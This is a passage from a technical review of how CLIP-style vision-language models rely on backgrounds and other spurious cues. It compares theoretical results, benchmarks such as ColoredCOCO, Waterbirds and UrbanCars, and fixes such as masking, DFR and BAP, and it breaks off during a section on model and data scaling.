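Wang and colleagues built their theorem on earlier work that was more favourable to CLIP. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the same two features, linear encoders and loss. They found that when the object variance is 1, the contrastive model gets about 69% of the conflicting images right. Its overall accuracy on balanced test data is at least 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. Under the same assumptions, a linear classifier trained on labels is right on at most a third of the conflicting images and at most two thirds overall.

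The two results differ mainly in the strength of the background, $\mu$. Xue and colleagues fix $\mu$ at 1, so the background is as strong as the object, while Theorem 1 requires $\mu$ to be at least 1.5 when the object variance is 1. In the corrected model, with a near-perfect correlation, accuracy on conflicting images falls below 50% once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.41. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies to CLIP depends on the strength of the background in real photographs, which neither theory estimates. Theorem 1 also does not include a classifier trained on labels, so it shows that the CLIP objective can produce a shortcut, but not that the objective is no better than supervised training.

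The advantage Xue and colleagues found comes from the term $\sigma_o^2$ in the score. The contrastive loss pushes an image away from every other caption in the batch, including captions for the same kind of object. To match a photograph of one cow with its own caption, the model has to learn how cows differ, which gives the object feature more weight. Training a classifier on labels doesn't reward learning those differences, because every cow has the same label. The classifier tends to rely on whichever feature varies least, and grass usually varies less than cows.

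That advantage requires captions that describe the individual cow. Xue and colleagues show that if captions only name the category, the $\sigma_o^2$ term disappears from the weight on the object. With an object variance of 1 and a near-perfect correlation, accuracy on conflicting images then falls from 69% to 50%, no better than guessing. Describing details of the background, such as the shade of the grass, makes no difference.

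In a separate model with many classes, they identify another way captions can help. Trees in pictures labelled "tree" may nearly always have green leaves, while trees behind wolves may be bare. If the wolf captions mention the bare trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees and green leaves are separate. A classifier trained on labels never learns that the wolf pictures contain trees.

This second mechanism requires many classes, and Xue and colleagues give a formula for how many. Suppose that the misleading cue is ten times as strong as the true one, and that features of other classes appear in an image at a third of their usual strength. The formula then requires more than 3,584 classes if the captions describe everything in the image. With 20,000 classes, the captions must mention each of the other visible features at least 18% of the time. Below that threshold, accuracy is at most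 50%. In this theory, broad data therefore helps because it contains more kinds of things, and only if the captions describe them.

### Experiments with coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on ColoredCOCO, which places nine kinds of object from the COCO photograph collection on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class have that class's own background colour, and the rest have one of ten other colours. In the shifted test images, each object appears on a colour that belongs to a different class.

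They fine-tuned (further trained) two of OpenAI's CLIP models with the CLIP objective and two styles of caption. One style named only the object ("a photo of" followed by its name), and the other also named the background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same image encoders as ordinary classifiers.

| Image encoder | Training on ColoredCOCO | Usual colours | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
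| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, object in caption | 95.67% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, object and colour in caption | 94.11% | 0.22% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 94.44% | 5.33% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.11% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, object in caption | 97.89% | 21.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, object and colour in caption | 97.11% | 1.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 94.78% | 1.33% |

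Before fine-tuning, changing the colours lowered the CLIP models' scores by less than 2 points, presumably because web images don't link these objects to particular colours. After fine-tuning, every model but one scored well below the 11% expected from guessing when the colours were changed, so the colours were steering them to the wrong class. The models scored 94% or more on the usual colours, where a model using only colour could score at most about 82%, so they had also learned about the objects. But when the object and the colour indicated different classes, the models usually followed the colour.

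Wang and colleagues conclude that the CLIP objective offers no meaningful robustness over supervised fine-tuning, and three of their four comparisons fit this. The exception is ViT-B/16 with captions that name only the object. It scored 21.00% on changed colours, compared with 1.33% for the supervised version, but its score still fell 77 points.

Both caption styles are fixed templates, so every picture of an object has the same description of that object. According to Xue and colleagues, such captions work like labels and give the contrastive loss no advantage. So although ColoredCOCO shows that a CLIP model can learn a shortcut from a correlation of only 80%, it does not test whether richer captions would prevent this. It also measures fine-tuning on a narrow task, which may differ from training on hundreds of millions of varied pairs.

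A follow-up experiment has the same limitation. To test whether a weak text encoder had caused the failure, Wang and colleagues used coloured images of handwritten digits and replaced the captions with exact codes for the digit and the colour. These codes contain nothing about how one handwritten 3 differs from another. They then reversed the usual link between colour and digit for two of the classes. In a version with only those two classes and a 90% correlation, the contrastive and supervised models both scored about 50.1%. With ten classes they scored 48.0% and 52.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

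Xue and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more informative captions. The task was to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In each class, 99.5% of the training images had that class's usual background colour, which was a shade of blue for one class and a shade of red for the other. The contrastive model was more robust than the supervised one when the captions specified the exact digit, but it lost this advantage as the captions became vaguer. Specifying the exact shade of the background had little effect, as their theory predicts. The comparison gives the contrastive model an advantage because the exact digit is more information than the two labels the supervised model received. A classifier trained on all ten digits might also have been more robust.

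Xue and colleagues' evidence from real photographs is weaker. They trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested them on six ImageNet variants. The contrastive models had more effective robustness than the supervised ones, and replacing the captions with labels reduced it. But the contrastive models had lower ordinary accuracy, so the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on the shifted sets. Xue and colleagues present their results as a correction to Fang and colleagues, who attributed nearly all of CLIP's robustness to its training images, but Fang and colleagues worked with far more data.

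*From What to How* (2025) covers more than 220 cases in which parts of a CLIP image encoder contributed unexpectedly to its confident answers, including cases with misleading visual cues, words printed in the image and ambiguous prompts. Here too, CLIP models had an advantage: they were better than linear classifiers at separating true examples of a class from images that contained only a misleading cue, though worse at handling ambiguous names and printed words. Some of the misleading cues came from an existing list of ImageNet artifacts, so the test may be harder for the classifiers trained on ImageNet.

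### What people leave out of captions

If detailed captions protect a model against shortcuts, it matters how much detail people include. People tend to leave out what readers will assume or do not need to know, which is called reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain this bias with the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that speakers try to give as much information as a conversation needs and no more. Someone posting a photograph from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people standing by the field. A larger crawl collects more captions from people with the same habits, so it does not fill in what they omit.

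Kamath and colleagues tested how leaving expected details out of captions affects models' handling of counting, spatial relations, negation and time, but not backgrounds. Their reasoning suggests that people will seldom write "on snow" under a picture of a polar bear, because readers expect the snow, and will be more likely to mention a surprising background, such as grass.

Older studies have measured how much captions omit. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) used 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled everything visible. The photographs had an average of 8.04 main objects, and captions mentioned an average of 2.7 of them, about a third. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) compared MS COCO captions with separate labels for 73 kinds of object, and the most under-reported object appeared in images about twice as often as in captions.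 Both studies used captions written to describe pictures for a dataset. Web captions have other purposes, so these figures may not apply to LAION.

In the linear model, adding "on snow" to the polar bear captions would not solve the problem, even though the model could then match the snow to the word "snow". The weight $c$ depends on how often snow in the image goes with "polar bear" in the caption, and mentioning the snow does not change that. The ColoredCOCO results fit this prediction, since naming the colour in the caption did not make the models more robust. CLIP's real loss is not linear, and captions that name backgrounds might help there if the same batch contains polar bears on snow and on grass. The training data would still need photographs of polar bears away from snow.

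In Xue and colleagues' theory, rich captions help protect against shortcuts by describing how one bear differs from another and what else appears in pictures of other things. People often omit these details, so web captions may offer less protection than the rich captions in the theory.

### Word co-occurrence in web captions

The captions themselves provide one way to measure which things tend to appear together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports such statistics for LAION-400M. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would if they were independent:

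$$PMI(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose "snow" appears in 1% of captions and "sledge" in 0.1%. If the words were independent, 0.001% of captions would contain both and the PMI would be 0. If 0.02% contain both, they appear together 20 times as often as expected, and the PMI is about 3.0 with natural logarithms. Because PMI divides by the frequency of each word, a pair doesn't score highly just because both words are common.

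One study generated images that each contained a pair of concepts and used them to test CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Zero-shot accuracy correlated strongly (0.97) with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two concepts appear together in captions than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for images in the top 5% of PMI values than for those in the bottom 5%. A common object was thus harder to recognise beside something it rarely appears with in captions. This is good evidence for co-occurrence shortcuts, though image generators may also draw unusual pairs less convincingly, which would lower accuracy too.

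*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In one of its retrieval tasks, between 17% and 44% of the test samples combined familiar objects in ways absent from the training data. Even for these new combinations, the frequency of each individual object in the training data consistently predicted CLIP's performance. The researchers infer that CLIP can learn each object separately even though objects do not occur independently in its training data. Both findings could hold, since a model may recognise an object in a new combination, but less reliably than in a familiar one.

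Neither study measured animals and their habitats, and reporting bias makes caption statistics a poor substitute for image counts for these pairs. If most people leave the snow out of their captions, the PMI of "polar bear" and "snow" will understate how often the two appear together in photographs. The second study had the same problem, because many of its images had background objects that their captions mentioned inconsistently.

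## What zero-shot Waterbirds results show, and what the prompt contributes

In the linear model, snow raised the score for "polar bear" although the prompt did not mention snow. On Waterbirds, the prompt often does mention the background, because the usual class names, "landbird" and "waterbird", contain "land" and "water". An answer based on the background then partly fits the prompt. This makes zero-shot Waterbirds scores hard to interpret, and the published scores vary widely.

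The table below collects eight zero-shot Waterbirds results from four papers with different aims. Rubinstein and colleagues tested masks. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) wanted models that can locate objects in an image. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for interpretable directions in CLIP's vectors. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained image encoders to ignore the background.

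| Image encoder | Training set | Prompts | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's set | "A photo of" plus each of 200 species names, then grouped | 83.6% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's set | The same | 72.9% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's set | Species names, compared with each part of the image | 70.1% | Ranasinghe and colleagues |
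| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | — | 51.3% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | WebLI-10B | — | 50.9% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| ConvNeXt-W (a convolutional network) | LAION | — | 47.2% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| ViT-B/16 | Conceptual 12M | Species names, compared with each part of the image | 38.8% | Ranasinghe and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | — | "a landbird" and "a waterbird" | 38.1% | Zhao and colleagues |

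A dash marks a detail not used in the comparisons below. Guessing would score 50%, so the three lowest models did worse than chance on at least one of the four groups. The highest score is above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. It is below six of the seven shortcut-reducing methods for ResNet-50s that Rubinstein and colleagues list, which score from 77.2% to 91.8%.

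The rows differ in several ways. The first two differ only in the image encoder, which changes the score by 10.7 points. Ranasinghe and colleagues' two models differ mainly in their training data (400 million pairs against 12 million), and their scores are 31.3 points apart. No two rows differ only in their prompts, but Ranasinghe and colleagues found that their results varied substantially with the prompts. The test images may also differ. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, the size of the training set, while Ranasinghe and colleagues used the 5,794 test images.

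### Reading all four groups

Worst-group accuracy leaves out the other three groups, whose accuracies help explain it. Ranasinghe and colleagues report accuracy on all four groups for OpenAI's CLIP and for two models they trained on Conceptual 12M, an ordinary CLIP model and a modified one called CLIPpy. Each drop is the difference in accuracy between one kind of bird on its usual background and the same kind on its unusual background.

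| | OpenAI's CLIP (400M pairs) | Ordinary CLIP (12M pairs) | CLIPpy (12M pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 88.3% | 80.2% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1% | 48.1% | 74.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.1% | 71.7% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Drop for waterbirds | 18.2 | 32.1 | 2.0 |
| Drop for landbirds | 8.6 | 32.9 | 4.1 |

OpenAI's CLIP has its lowest accuracy, 70.1%, on waterbirds on land. If we weight the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, its average accuracy is about 96%, because nearly three quarters of the weight falls on landbirds on land.

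The background clearly matters, since the model misclassifies both kinds of bird more often on the wrong one. The error rate rises by more percentage points for waterbirds (from 11.7% to 29.9%), but by a larger factor for landbirds (from 0.9% to 9.5%). The increase is 2.6-fold for waterbirds and more than tenfold for landbirds, though the landbird ratio is unstable because the model makes so few mistakes with landbirds on land.

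But the background does not explain everything in the first column. On the wrong background, the model recognises 90.5% of landbirds but only 70.1% of waterbirds, which suggests a bias towards "landbird" whatever the scenery. Such a bias lowers worst-group accuracy, but adding a fixed amount to the waterbird score of every image can remove it. If scores have the same logistic spread in every group, the amount that makes the two mismatched groups equal would bring both to about 83%. Waterbirds on water would rise to 94%, and landbirds on land would fall to 98%. Worst-group accuracy would rise by about 12 points without any change to the image vectors or the background information in them.

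Changing the prompts can have the same effect as adding this fixed amount, so two papers could test the same image encoder with different prompts and report quite different worst-group accuracies.

### A modified model trained on 12 million pairs

Ranasinghe and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's CLIP is more sensitive to spurious correlations than CLIPpy, although OpenAI trained it on about 33 times as many image-text pairs. The table supports this by either measure. An unusual background lowers CLIPpy's accuracy by 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds, and multiplies its error rate by only 1.1 and 1.3. CLIPpy's worst-group accuracy, 74.9%, is also slightly higher than that of OpenAI's model. On the usual backgrounds, though, CLIPpy is 11 to 15 points less accurate.

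An ordinary CLIP Vision Transformer gathers information about the whole picture in one extra vector, whereas CLIPpy takes the largest value across all patches for each entry of the image vector, so each entry comes from a single place in the picture. CLIPpy's encoders are also pretrained. The image encoder starts as DINO, a network trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and the text encoder starts as Sentence-T5, a language model trained to represent whole sentences. CLIPpy has therefore learned from more data than its 12 million training pairs.

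The scoring method also favours CLIPpy. Ranasinghe and colleagues compare each location in the image with the names of the waterbirds, the names of the landbirds and the word "background". They discard the locations that best match "background" and choose the class that best fits the rest. This discards the scenery if the model can tell where the bird is. CLIPpy often can, but they found that CLIP tends to label every location as the main object, so the scenery stays in.

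The fairest comparison in the table is between the two models trained on the same 12 million pairs. The drops are over 32 points for one and 4 or less for the other, so design and starting weights can greatly change background reliance even when the web data stays the same. The comparison provides little evidence about whether more data would help.

### What the class names contribute

The effect of the class names follows from how zero-shot classification works. Let $v$ be the image vector and let $t_w$ and $t_l$ be the text vectors for the waterbird and landbird prompts. The model answers "waterbird" when

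$$v \cdot (t_w - t_l) > 0$$

Only the difference between the two text vectors affects the answer, so whatever the prompts have in common, such as the idea of a bird, cancels out. If the text encoder represented "waterbird" as "water" plus "bird" and "landbird" as "land" plus "bird", the difference would be "water" minus "land", and the classifier would sort photographs by their scenery. Real text encoders are also trained on captions that use "waterbird" for ducks and herons, so the difference should include some information about the birds themselves, though how much depends on the model.

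Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, found a sign of this problem in a CLIP ViT-L/14. They measured how far the vector for "a photo of a waterbird" lay from the image vectors of each group, relative to the spread of that group. By this measure, landbirds on water were closer to the prompt than waterbirds on land. The measure leaves out the "landbird" prompt, which also affects the answer, and a group can seem close just because its images vary a lot. The result suggests that water backgrounds bring images closer to the waterbird prompt, but it doesn't show how many mistakes this causes.

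Rubinstein and colleagues compared each image with 200 prompts instead of using the two class names. Each prompt was "A photo of" followed by a species name from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection. They then checked whether the best-matching species was a waterbird or a landbird. The model does not have to identify the exact species, so labeling a western gull as a herring gull still counts as correct because both are waterbirds.

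Using species names removes most of the habitat words from the prompts, but the names can still be associated with habitats. Photographs of albatrosses mostly show the sea, so "Laysan albatross" may still match a picture of the sea better than a picture of a forest. Ranasinghe and colleagues' species lists even include landbirds whose names suggest water, such as the northern waterthrush, the seaside sparrow and the marsh wren.

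Those lists also contain five kingfishers, again as landbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues counted only seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds. Many people would call a kingfisher a waterbird. With the two-word prompts, a model that gave this answer for a kingfisher pasted onto a lake would be marked wrong and would seem to rely on the lake.

The species method also has a bias, because its lists contain 157 landbirds and 43 waterbirds. A model that picked a species at random would answer "landbird" 78.5% of the time. We should therefore expect a model that cannot identify a bird to choose a landbird more often, which mainly lowers accuracy on waterbirds.

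The species method is still the better way to measure background reliance, because a low score is less likely to reflect how the model interprets the word "waterbird". CLIP does better with this method than with the two-word prompts, but ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy of 83.6% still means that it misclassifies about one in six images in that group.

### Whether the bird is still in the image vector

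When a model classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, its image vector may contain too little information about the bird, or the vector may contain enough but the prompts may give more weight to the scenery. Better prompts or a different classifier could help only in the second case.

Rubinstein and colleagues used masks to test the encoder on images showing the bird and little else. The table gives ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy with the species prompts. In all but the first two rows, the masks come from the segmentation model HQES, and these rows differ in how the researchers chose among the regions it found.

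| Input | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6% |
| The dataset's own bird masks | 96.7% |
| Region with the highest probability for the correct label | 96.0% |
| Region on which five CLIP models are least uncertain | 86.8% |
| Region with the highest probability for any label | 78.6% |

With accurate masks, the worst group's error rate falls from 16.4% to 3.3%, so the encoder can recognise almost all of these birds. The ResNet-50 improves from 72.9% to 92.5% with HQES masks and the correct label. As on CounterAnimal, cropping also enlarges the bird, so removing the scenery may not explain the whole gain.

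The last two rows show that the improvement from masking depends heavily on finding the bird. Most of the improvement disappears without the correct label. Choosing the region that gives the most confident answer is worse than not masking at all, perhaps because a region containing only scenery can also produce a confident answer.

Retraining only the final classifier tests what the vector of the whole image contains more directly than masking, which changes the picture before the model processes it. Zaazou and Thomas report results for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a new last layer using group labels. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, DFR reached 91.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the same type of model used zero-shot. A linear classifier can therefore identify the bird from the vectors if its training data shows that the background is unreliable.

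Zhao and colleagues instead kept the prompts and removed background information from the image vectors. They split each ViT-B/32 image vector into 50 components, using a rotation that gives each image large values on only a few of them. To interpret each component, they matched it with descriptions of the form "A {bird} with a {background} background". They treated a component as background if its best matches shared a background but named different birds. They then set the background components to zero and rebuilt each vector from the rest.

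| ViT-B/32 with "a landbird" and "a waterbird" | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Vectors rebuilt from all 50 components | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Vectors rebuilt without background components | 89.6% | 60.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 points. The second row is a control, in which breaking up and rebuilding the vectors had almost no effect by itself, so the improvement came from deleting the background components. The original vectors therefore held information about the birds that the background had been outweighing. But 39.3% of the worst group was still misclassified, either because some background information remained in the other components or because the two-word prompts describe the birds badly.

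A related approach works inside the encoder. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) switched off attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) that respond to location. This leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but someone has to decide which heads carry the unwanted information.

### Training an encoder to ignore the background

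Zaazou and Thomas changed the image encoder itself. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), starts from the idea that the vector of a scene is roughly the sum of a vector for the object and one for the background. To check this, they pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the vector $v_{ab}$ of each composite with the vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$ of the object and the background alone:

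$$S = \cos(v_{ab},\; v_a + v_b)$$

The average S over 300,000 composites was 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, but only 0.72 to 0.75 for Vision Transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet labels. The researchers take this as evidence that CLIP-style models encode a scene as a sum of its parts.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that ignored the background entirely could also score well. If $v_{ab}$ equaled $v_a$, S would be $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the object and background vectors. A $c$ of 0.35 is enough to give 0.82. Image vectors in CLIP-style models tend to point in similar directions, so $c$ is probably well above zero.

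Zaazou and Thomas' test on text illustrates the problem. The vectors for two single words had an average cosine of 0.61 in the ViT-B/16 text encoder, so a model that ignored one of the words would score about 0.90, and the measured score was 0.90.

BAP itself can be judged by its results. It has two stages:

1. For each cut-out object, paste it onto K random backgrounds, compute the image vectors with a frozen copy of the encoder, and average them. The average, rescaled to length one, is the object's anchor. Its background part is roughly the same for every object, because random backgrounds average out, and the leftover variation shrinks in proportion to 1/K.
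2. Paste the object onto new random backgrounds and train the encoder to give every composite a vector close to the anchor. The loss is one minus the cosine between the two.

Many backgrounds share one target, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving an object the same vector on every background. The Waterbirds tests used birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds and backgrounds from Places.

Zaazou and Thomas then tested the encoders with ordinary zero-shot classification and with a linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and trains a linear classifier on its vectors using the Waterbirds labels. They trained the probe on the usual training set, with its 95% correlation, and on a harder version where every bird is on its usual background. They also trained a control encoder on the same composites with ordinary class labels and no anchors. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

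| Encoder and test | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| BAP, zero-shot | 72.1% | 59.1% |
| Original, probe trained at 95% | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Original, probe trained at 100% | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Control, probe trained at 100% | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| BAP, probe trained at 100% | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The 100% version is a strict test because the probe can fit the labels using either the bird or the scenery. With the original CLIP encoder, the probe mostly learned the scenery and reached 24.5% worst-group accuracy. After BAP, the same procedure reached 91.8%, so the vectors must contain little background information that a linear classifier can use. Zaazou and Thomas believe this is the first result above 90% under a perfect correlation. The control shows that exposure to birds on random backgrounds accounts for part of the gain, and BAP adds about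 16 to 20 points more.

They repeated the 100% test with ViT-B/16 encoders trained on LAION, OpenAI's set, DataComp and Meta's MetaCLIP set. Probes on the original encoders scored between 19.6% and 22.3%, so the probe still learned the background with all four training sets. After BAP, all four scored above 91%. The control scores varied much more, with 63.6% for DataComp and 87.4% for OpenAI's set.

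The zero-shot rows give the clearest evidence about the prompts. After BAP, the SigLIP 2 encoder's worst-group accuracy was 92.7% with a probe but only 59.1% zero-shot. On Zaazou and Thomas' measure of how far vectors shift when the background changes, relative to their ordinary spread, BAP had cut the encoder's score from 36.8 to 2.5. The encoder hardly reacted to the background, so the text vectors must separate the two classes badly, either because of the class names or because BAP moved the image vectors out of line with the text. A worst-group accuracy of around 50% for an untreated model may also include errors of this kind, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model relies on the background.

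### What the fixes assume

Each of these methods needs someone to know what the shortcut is, or to supply data that reveals it.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Masking | A way to tell which region is the target object |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | Group labels, and examples of birds on the wrong background |
| Deleting background components | Text that names the possible backgrounds |
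| BAP | Cut-out objects, and a shortcut that is separate from the object |

BAP needs fairly few cut-outs, and they don't have to be exact. In the 100% test, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with accurate masks, 90.5% with masks that cut off parts of the bird, and 82.5% with plain boxes. Using 50 birds gave results within 3 points of using the full set of roughly 5,000, provided each bird appeared on enough backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas accept that the method would not work when the shortcut is part of the object, as in tests where a facial feature is the misleading cue.

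Methods that adjust the similarity scores have similar requirements. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues lower an image's similarity to a group's prompt if the image is unlike a reference set of pictures from that group. They need some sample images from every group and prompts that describe the backgrounds. If the samples have no background labels, they use CLIP to guess the labels. They note that one earlier method assumes the background labels of the test images are known, and that another relies on a language model to suggest the misleading cues, which the model may get wrong.

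These conditions are easy to meet on Waterbirds, which has only two, known backgrounds. For a model that has to recognise thousands of species in web photographs, nobody has a list of the surroundings that mislead it. Removing the background with BAP also makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes, an ability a user may want.

### From pasted birds to natural photographs

Waterbirds, like UrbanCars, uses objects pasted onto backgrounds, so a drop in accuracy between backgrounds is hard to attribute to the objects themselves. But some of the resulting scenes don't occur in nature, such as an albatross in a bamboo forest. Failures on these images show that the background can mislead a model, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

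High scores on pasted images also do not guarantee good results elsewhere. In one experiment, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors at right angles, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on pasted images like those used in training, but as low as 11.7% on real-world tests. The encoder had learned to ignore the background by discarding most of its information about objects.

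Full BAP carries over to natural photographs, with smaller gains. Zaazou and Thomas tested it on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, with probes trained on data where the background always matched the species. Worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original encoders. In the zero-shot test of SigLIP 2 on one pair, bramblings and bulbuls, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.3% to 56.7%, still not much better than guessing.

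NICO++ is a collection of natural photographs in varied settings. Training BAP on its vehicles, excluding trucks and motorbikes, raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on cars versus trucks from 56.5% to 63.1%. The encoder had therefore learned something that applies beyond the objects it was trained on.

Zhao and colleagues tested their deletion method on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera photos with 182 animal classes, where the misleading attribute is the camera's location. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to only 18.8%, so most of the remaining errors must have other causes or involve background information that the method did not find.

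## Whether more pairs or larger models reduce background reliance

Every fix for Waterbirds requires someone to know which backgrounds mislead the model, whereas training a larger network or collecting more pairs does not. In the linear model of CLIP, adding more pairs of the same kind leaves the weight on the background unchanged, but that model doesn't cover network size. A larger image encoder could plausibly capture more of the details that distinguish animals, and so rely less on the background.

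Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Sarridis and colleagues found that the number of training pairs predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while model size does not. Wang and colleagues found that larger models do better on CounterAnimal, while more pairs alone bring little improvement.

### The 194 models and their three tests

Sarridis and colleagues tested every model in OpenCLIP, a public library of CLIP-style models, except two that needed too much computing power. The 194 models span 16 families and 24 training datasets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs. They ran three zero-shot tests on each model. ImageNet accuracy measures general recognition. In CelebA, the task is to identify whether a celebrity in a portrait has blonde hair, and the misleading cue is gender, because the dataset has few blond men. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background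 and the companion object.

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars from three existing collections. They used a segmentation network to cut the cars out of Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. The scenes came from Places, excluding any that already contained people, cars or the companion objects. The companions came from LVIS, where objects are already outlined. Cows, horses and sheep were the country companions, and fireplugs, parking meters, traffic lights and signs were the city ones. Each car was scaled to fit a square half as wide as the 256-pixel image, and each companion to fit a square a quarter as wide, so the car's square covers 25% of the picture and the companion's about 6%. Most of the rest is scenery. In the test images, all combinations of car, scene and companion are equally common.

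An unusual background and an unusual companion object reduce accuracy much more together than separately. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on the skewed UrbanCars images was 98.5% accurate on images with the training proportions. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background was unusual, 10.1 when only the companion was, and 61.4 when both were, which is more than three times the sum of the separate losses. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern with their own ResNet-50, which lost 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points in the same three cases. A low worst-group score on UrbanCars is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the background alone.

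As with "waterbird", some of the errors in the zero-shot version may come from the class names. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country" in their prompts, because those words would also describe the background. For urban cars they used "a photo of a compact car" and the same prompt with "sports" and "sedan", and for country cars they used "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". But 34 of the 68 country models that Li and colleagues list are SUVs, and another 13 are vans or minivans. A CLIP model that scores a minivan as closer to a compact car than to a pickup will be wrong whatever the background. The country list also includes an Aston Martin convertible, apparently by mistake.

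### Correlations across all the models

Sarridis and colleagues first used Spearman correlations to measure how well each property of a model predicts its scores. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the models, such as one by size and one by accuracy. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Property | UrbanCars worst group | CelebA worst group | ImageNet accuracy |
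|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Patches per image | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Image size | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Patch size | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.60 |

Larger models are clearly better on ImageNet, but size has almost no relationship with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The number of training pairs keeps most of its predictive power on UrbanCars. General accuracy also predicts UrbanCars results poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models that scored 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%.

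These correlations come from existing models, which differ in many ways at once. A model trained on 10 billion pairs usually also has a newer training recipe, smaller patches and higher resolution. Sometimes two properties overlap completely. The average scores for Meta's Perception Encoder family are identical to those for the 5.4-billion-pair MetaCLIP dataset, so the study can't separate the effect of that encoder's design from the effect of its data.

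The correlation with data size may also be largely due to some very small training sets. CommonPool, a web collection that Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, comes in four sizes. The table gives average scores for the models trained on each size.

| CommonPool pairs | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
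| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Worst-group accuracy is much higher with more data, up to a billion pairs, but a model that scores 3.8% on ImageNet can recognise very little. From 1 billion to 12.8 billion pairs, ImageNet accuracy rises by 20.7 points while the UrbanCars score falls slightly. The encoders also differ between rows, so this is only a rough comparison.

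When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the UrbanCars test with OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. They conclude that the overall trend is unchanged, since model size still matters less than data size. But they count a correlation of 0.19 as statistically significant for image size, so the finding that model size is irrelevant depends on how the prompts are worded.

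Their breakdown by type of image is more informative about backgrounds.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background and companion | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Unusual background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Unusual companion only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both unusual | 0.16 | 0.54 |

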